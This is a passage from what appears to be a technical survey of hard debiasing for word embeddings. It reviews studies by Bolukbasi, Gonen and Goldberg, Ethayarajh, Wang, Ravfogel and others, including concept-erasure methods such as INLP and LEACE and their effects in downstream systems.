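A rough estimate, which none of these papers makes, explains the steady benchmarks. Before rescaling, neutralizing two words *w* and *v* changes their similarity by

$$w\cdot v-w_\perp\cdot v_\perp=(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g).$$

The average occupation word in w2vNEWS has a gender component of about 0.08. Removing it lowers the similarity between two such words that lean the same way by about 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.006, on a scale from −1 to 1. The change is larger for strongly stereotyped words. In the workshop paper, the crowd's stereotype words had a variance of 0.02 along the he–she line, which implies a typical component of about 0.14 and a change in similarity of about 0.02.

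Hard debiasing barely changes most similarities between neutral words, so the embedding stays both useful and biased. The changes are too small to reorder many of the pairs in RG or WS, or to move "nurse" far from "receptionist".

Bolukbasi and colleagues had named this kind of bias indirect bias. They write that hard debiasing significantly reduces it, but their evidence is a single example. Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on the line from "football" to "softball" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator. This is an improvement, since receptionist, registered nurse and waitress dropped out, but bookkeeper remained.

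Their measure of indirect bias, β, could not have shown whether the method removed gender bias. It is the share of the similarity between two words that disappears after removing the gender direction, *g*. Hard debiasing leaves neutral words with no component along *g*, so β is then zero for every pair of them, even if they keep many stereotyped neighbours.

### Bias among the neutral words

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether words' original gender lean could be recovered from their debiased vectors. They took the hard-debiased embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released, excluded the gender-specific words, and labelled each of the remaining 26,189 words male or female according to its lean in the original embedding. They then tried to predict those labels from the debiased vectors.

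In one experiment, the k-means algorithm sorted the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups using only their positions in the embedding. In another, a classifier trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words was tested on the other 4,000. A third experiment measured the correlation between a word's original lean and how many of its nearest neighbours had originally leaned male.

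| Test | Original | Hard-debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier predicts the label | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original lean | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| Same correlation, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 |

Guessing would get about half the labels right in the first two tests, so hard debiasing removed only a small part of the gender information a program can recover. The drop is largest for professions, but the correlation there is still substantial. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in GN-GloVe, an embedding that other researchers had trained from the start to confine gender to one coordinate. In the same tests, clustering was 85.6% accurate and the classifier 96.53%.

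Some of what remains may not be gender bias. The most female-leaning words include "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning ones include "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic, with sport on one side and clothes and childcare on the other, and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep words on the same topic together. The tests can't distinguish a gender association from a topic that happens to lean one way. A few words, such as "mums", arguably belonged on the gender-specific list.

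However, the distinction matters less for the harms that motivated debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on a company's past decisions to sort résumés. If those decisions favoured men, the program can learn to prefer words that cluster with other male-leaning words, even when none of them is closer to "he" than to "she". They consider this more likely to cause discrimination than analogies, which they call "party tricks". This seems right, so equal distance from "he" and "she" is too weak a standard.

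### A guarantee for the chosen pairs

In the same year, however, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that subtracting a gender subspace is, under certain conditions, equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. This seems to suggest that subtraction can remove gender bias.

The proof starts from the fact that models such as word2vec and GloVe implicitly factorize a table *M*. Its entry $M_{w,x}$ records how strongly word *w* co-occurs with word *x*, and it equals the inner product of a vector for *w* and a separate "context" vector for *x*. Suppose the context vectors are simply the word vectors multiplied by a constant λ. Then for a gendered pair *x*, *y*,

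$$M_{w,x}-M_{w,y}=\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y).$$

Subtracting from *w* its component in the span of the pair differences makes the right-hand side zero for every chosen pair. In the table rebuilt from the new vectors, *w* co-occurs equally with both words of each pair, such as "he" and "she" or "man" and "woman".

The guarantee holds only if the method removes the full span of the differences, the vectors keep their original lengths, and the embedding reproduces *M* without error. Hard debiasing as published meets none of these conditions. It removes only the top component, and it rescales the vectors first. The third condition fails mainly for stereotyped words, which are the words that most need debiasing. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured each word's gender association in an embedding trained on Wikipedia and compared it with the value that an error-free embedding would give. For 68 stereotyped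 words, the average strength was 0.450, compared with an error-free value of 0.253. For "nurse" it was 1.047, compared with 0.190. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, there was almost no difference.

Even when the conditions hold, the theorem covers only the chosen pairs. A word that is unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" may still be biased with respect to "policeman" and "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain Gonen and Goldberg's clusters, and the two results are compatible. In the imaginary unbiased corpus, "nurse" appears as often with "he" as with "she", but it could still appear more often with "receptionist" than with "captain".

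Removing more directions doesn't solve this. When Kresin and colleagues removed a single principal component, WEAT scores barely changed, even when it was the first, which carries almost all the direct bias. As they removed larger groups of components, the scores fell unevenly and sometimes rose again, while the damage to the embedding kept increasing. Their experiments used plain projection, without the equalize step.

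Gonen and Goldberg also found WEAT associations in the hard-debiased embedding. Female names were still closer to family words and male names to career words, and similar tests of arts against mathematics and arts against science gave p-values of 0.00016 and 0.047. But WEAT is unreliable. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that it tends to overestimate bias, and with one word in each set they could make "door" more male than "curtain" or more female, depending on whether they used "masculine" and "feminine" or "man" and "woman". The clusters and the classifier are stronger evidence that bias remains.

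### A test of the extended word list

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested the list of gender-specific words that the 2016 classifier had extended beyond the original 218. They call the crowd test "unorthodox" because it generates new analogies after debiasing and so doesn't show which of the old ones remained. Instead, they took a fixed set of appropriate and biased analogies from the 2016 paper and measured how strongly each pair differed along the gender direction before and after debiasing.

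With the extended list, only 16.5% of the strong appropriate analogies remained, compared with 80.0% of the strong biased ones, the opposite of what debiasing should achieve. They then tried their own rule, which uses one direction from defining pairs like "man" and "woman" and another from stereotyped pairs like "doctor" and "midwife". It debiases a word only if the word leans more along the stereotype direction. This rule kept 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the biased ones.

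Some of the stark contrast with the crowd result may come from the set-up. The crowd judged a Google News embedding with the 218 hand-checked words exempt, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues used their Wikipedia embedding and exempted the classifier's longer list. They found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" wrongly included in that list, and Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, found "blondes".

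But a few bad entries can't explain figures this extreme. "Queen", "king", "mother" and "father" are all among the 218 seed words, so debiasing should leave the analogies between them intact. "Nurse" and "surgeon" are not, so debiasing should remove the whole gender component of their difference, unless the classifier added one of them to the list. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that the list lacks "godfather", but it is one of the 218. If they had mistakenly debiased the listed words and spared the rest, the results would look much like the ones they report. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but someone should repeat the test before anyone relies on the percentages. The comparison may also overstate how well their own rule works, because they don't say whether they excluded from the test the stereotyped pairs that define its second direction.

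## How has later work reused and changed the method?

Most later versions keep the central step of hard debiasing, which is to subtract a bias component from word vectors. Researchers have changed which groups the method covers, how they find the bias direction and which words they apply it to. The largest gain came from learning the direction from thousands of words instead of ten word pairs. Tests inside working systems gave mixed results, and in one test hard debiasing widened the gender gap.

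### Race and religion

The ten defining pairs can describe only two groups. To cover race and religion, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) used larger defining sets in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, with one word per group. A set for religion, for example, has one word each for Christians, Jews and Muslims. They centred each set and ran PCA as in 2016, but kept the first few components as the bias subspace. Neutralizing removes all of these components, and equalizing works on the same sets. The drawback is that a word's component no longer shows which group it leans towards, because a subspace for three religions has no equivalent of the gender direction's female and male ends.

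Manzini and colleagues tested this on a word2vec embedding trained on about 56 million sentences by Reddit users in the United States. Their measure, MAC, takes words for the groups (such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque") and words that should have no link to them (such as "violent"), and averages the cosine distance between the two kinds. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so a score of 1 means that the words are unrelated on average. (They call it a similarity, but the formula averages distances.)

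| MAC, nearer 1 is better | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 | 0.747 |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 | 0.894 |

All six changes are statistically significant, but MAC is a poor measure of bias because it doesn't compare the groups. If "mosque" were at distance 0.7 from "violent" and "church" at 1.3, the average would be a perfect 1. If both were at 0.7, the score would be bad even though the two words were equally close to "violent".

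Manzini and colleagues also used λ = 0.2 for soft debiasing, yet it changed the gender and race scores more than hard debiasing did. The results in the 2016 paper leave the same puzzle about that setting.

Manzini and colleagues also used the debiased vectors in programs that label words in sentences. With hard debiasing, the F-score for part-of-speech tagging fell by 0.010 for gender, 0.012 for race and 0.035 for religion. Scores for finding names and phrases rose slightly, but some of the reported gains are impossible. For example, a gain of 0.0103 on a starting F-score of 0.9971 would exceed the maximum of 1. Manzini and colleagues doubt that many of these changes are significant. They also repeated Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test and found that words with similar biases still cluster after debiasing, though less so when more components are removed.

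### A different gender subspace

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction, since common and rare words lie in different regions of an embedding regardless of meaning. In *Double-Hard Debias*, they retrained GloVe on a corpus in which the sentences containing "boy" appeared twice. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the other pairs' difference vectors also changed. The contexts of "boy" stayed the same, so its frequency probably caused most of the change.

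Their remedy removes one more direction before hard debiasing:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from every vector.
2. Compute the principal components of the whole embedding. Each one is a candidate for removal.
3. For each candidate, remove it from the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, apply hard debiasing to them, and sort them into two clusters with k-means.
4. Choose the candidate whose removal makes the clusters match the original male and female labels least well.
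5. Remove that component from every word, then apply hard debiasing as usual.

In a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia, this procedure chose the second component, and in a word2vec embedding the eighth. For GloVe, Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Test (%) | Original | Hard | Double-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match labels, 500 words per gender | 100.0 | 62.1 | 55.5 |
| Clusters match labels, 1,000 words per gender | 100.0 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
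| Google analogies | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Grammar analogies (as in 2016) | 54.2 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Sorting words into categories, AP | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| Same, ESSLLI | 72.7 | 79.5 | 72.7 |
| Same, Battig | 51.2 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Same, BLESS | 81.0 | 84.5 | 79.5 |

Part of the clustering gain is to be expected, because the algorithm picks the component whose removal gives the best result on this same test, using the same 1,000 words as the first row. It also never measures frequency, so the component it removes may encode something else. The usefulness scores are close to the original's, as Wang and colleagues point out, but Double-Hard Debias does worse than plain hard debiasing on all four category tests. The two methods are almost equal on the WEAT test of career and family words, with effect sizes of 1.53 and 1.55, down from 1.81.

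Plain hard debiasing also does much better here than in Gonen and Goldberg's test, where the clusters still matched 92.5% of the labels. How much gender information remains evidently depends on the embedding and implementation details.

Vargas and Cotterell questioned whether the gender subspace should be flat. They replaced PCA with kernel PCA, which maps the vectors into a space with many more dimensions and finds straight directions there that correspond to curved shapes in the original space. With word2vec vectors, a classifier could still recover a word's original gender lean 70.2% of the time after linear debiasing and about 72% after each of three nonlinear versions. With GloVe vectors, the classifier was right about 75% of the time after linear debiasing and after two of the nonlinear versions. The third version was far worse, at 91.4%.

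Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption, though only for the kernels they tried. But a classifier is still right 70% of the time, so linear and nonlinear subspaces both miss some gender information. Every version they compare learns its subspace from the same ten word pairs, and the choice of pairs may matter more than the subspace's shape.

### Learning what to remove

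In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) compared the ten pairs against learned directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts with words labelled male, female or neutral according to where they fall on the he–she line. They train a linear classifier to predict the label, remove the directions it uses from every vector, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. With two labels, each round is the 2016 neutralize step without the rescaling and with the classifier's weights in place of *g*.

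They ran iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors with 7,500 words per label. After ten rounds, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words only 54.4% of the time. When they instead removed the differences between the words in each of the 2016 method's ten pairs, the classifier was right 80.7% of the time. The comparison favors INLP, which trains on the same kind of label used in the test, but the large gap still suggests that the choice of pairs limits the 2016 method more than projection does.

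After 35 rounds, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, and two k-means clusters that had matched the labels perfectly no longer did. But the correlation between a profession's original gender lean and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, but removing one direction is enough to block a linear classifier. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual convex measures of error, exactly when the groups have the same average vector. This is because a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector get the same average score.

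With two groups, then, removing δ, the difference between their averages, is enough. INLP needs many rounds because its classifiers generally find directions other than δ, so some of δ remains after each round. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares a single projection based on averages with 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed fewer nearest neighbours, although INLP had better WEAT scores.

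LEACE adds the condition that the vectors should change as little as possible. Let μ be the average of all the vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how their entries vary together. For two groups, and if Σ has an inverse, the general formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

This subtracts a multiple of δ from *x*, just as neutralizing subtracts a multiple of *g*. The covariance matrix sets the size of the multiple so that the average squared change is as small as possible while the guarantee still holds. If the vectors average to zero and vary equally in all directions, the formula is the same as the neutralize step without the rescaling, with *g* pointing along δ.

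The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and after INLP a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to block nonlinear classifiers too, in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They could often block a classifier of the same type they had trained against, but a small neural network was still right 97% of the time whichever type they chose. The LEACE paper conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

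Even a linear score can remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can rank one group above the other even when their averages are equal. Suppose four women score 0, 0, 0 and 4, and four men all score 1. Both groups average 1, but a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman three times out of four.

The guarantee also holds only for the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note, for example, that gender may still be recoverable among nurses alone, so in some experiments they trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession.

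Concept erasure doesn't solve the problem of choosing the neutral words either. When applied to the whole vocabulary, it removes gender from "queen" as well as "nurse", as Schmidt's vector rejection did, so anyone who wants to keep the gender of "queen" still needs a list of exceptions. INLP's labels also come from the he–she line, so its training data may leave out gender associations that this line misses.

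### Inside working systems

Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that applications could use their debiased embeddings without amplifying gender bias, but they didn't test any applications. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi tested one in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019). They trained a neural network to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. For each occupation, they measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the network classified correctly, then averaged the gaps across occupations.

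| Word vectors | Accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 |
| Original GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 |
| Hard debiasing with every word neutralized | 81.7% | 0.069 |

Hard debiasing made the gap about 30% wider. Prost and colleagues explain that it removes noise but leaves the gender signal. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary embeddings their small gender components partly hide the signal from words like "she" and "his". In support of this, a classifier could identify the person's gender from the network's internal representation 86% of the time with the original vectors, 88% with the hard-debiased ones, and only 66% when every word was neutralized. The equalize step may contribute to the problem, since it pushes "he" and "she" further apart along *g*.

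When every word is neutralized, equalizing gives "he" and "she" the same vector, the opposite of its usual effect. This merging is essential, since neutralizing every word without equalizing gave a gap of 0.103, worse than no debiasing. Merging the pairs without neutralizing gave 0.080.

Debiased embeddings did better in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. For *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a system should link "he" to the physician, and it should do equally well when the pronoun is "she". This is a type 1 sentence, which requires knowledge of the world, while type 2 sentences can be settled by grammar alone. The bias score is the difference in F-score, in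 points, between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

Zhao and colleagues first replaced all names in the training data of a neural system with neutral codes, which left gaps of 21.3 points on type 1 and 16.1 on type 2. Switching to debiased embeddings cut the gaps to 7.9 and 0.9, and the system's score on OntoNotes, a standard benchmark, barely changed, from 66.4 to 66.5. When they also added a copy of the training data with the genders swapped, the gaps were 1.1 and 2.1 and were no longer statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they used hard or soft debiasing.

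Wang and colleagues later ran the same kind of system with several versions of hard debiasing:

| Word vectors | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 29.0 | 15.2 | 66.5 |
| Hard debiasing | 19.7 | 2.3 | 66.2 |
| Hard debiasing of every word | 10.4 | 3.6 | 66.0 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 7.7 | 0.9 | 66.4 |

This is better evidence for Double-Hard Debias than the clustering test, because the algorithm doesn't tune itself to coreference.

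The two tasks probably give different results because the stereotype enters at different points. In WinoBias, the system compares a pronoun with words like "secretary", so removing the gender component of "secretary" removes part of the stereotype. In the biographies, the network must predict the occupation, and it can learn from its training examples that "she" makes "nurse" more likely, regardless of the vector for "nurse".

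Concept erasure had a similar difficulty with biographies. The LEACE paper applies its method to the output of BERT, a language model that gives each text its own vector. The typical gap between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the occupation classifier to the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158 and improved accuracy by less than one point. This can happen because LEACE's guarantee covers the average vectors of all women and all men, which it makes equal, while the gap compares women and men within one occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore requires equal averages within each category of the task.

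### Current uses

Researchers can still apply hard debiasing with standard libraries such as Responsibly and WEFE. Sugino and Itoh's 2025 visualization tool lets users adjust the strength of hard debiasing for different groups of words. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) wrote *FairLangProc*, a Python package of bias tests and debiasing methods for language models, including WinoBias and a version of WEAT for models such as BERT. One existing approach they list is to project a model's internal vectors onto a bias-free subspace, which extends the neutralize step from words to whole texts.

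Language models need a different procedure because they have no single vector for a word. The vector for "nurse" depends on the sentence and changes from layer to layer, so words like "grandmother" and "grandfather" have no fixed pair of vectors to equalize. The LEACE paper goes through the layers in order. At each layer, it fits an eraser, applies it and passes the edited vectors to the next. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited model might not work, since an edit to one layer changes what the later layers receive.

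The experiment erased information about parts of speech, not gender, from LLaMA and Pythia models. In the smallest LLaMA model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69, so the model relies heavily on this information. The operation is a linear subtraction, as in 2016, but the directions come from labelled text, and it is applied to every word.

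Xiao and Li (2026) study grammatical gender, which English hardly has. In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, so a method that treats every trace of gender as bias would count this grammar as a stereotype. For *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, they collected almost 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, placed them in neutral template sentences, and looked for the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in BERT-style models. They aim to remove this direction from words like "luna" while keeping the difference between "actor" and "actriz" (actress).

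Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one worked better than two methods that train a classifier. This is consistent with the LEACE result that the difference between averages is exactly what must be removed. The template sentences also gave a purer direction than nouns weighted by how strongly they were associated with social gender in Wikipedia text.
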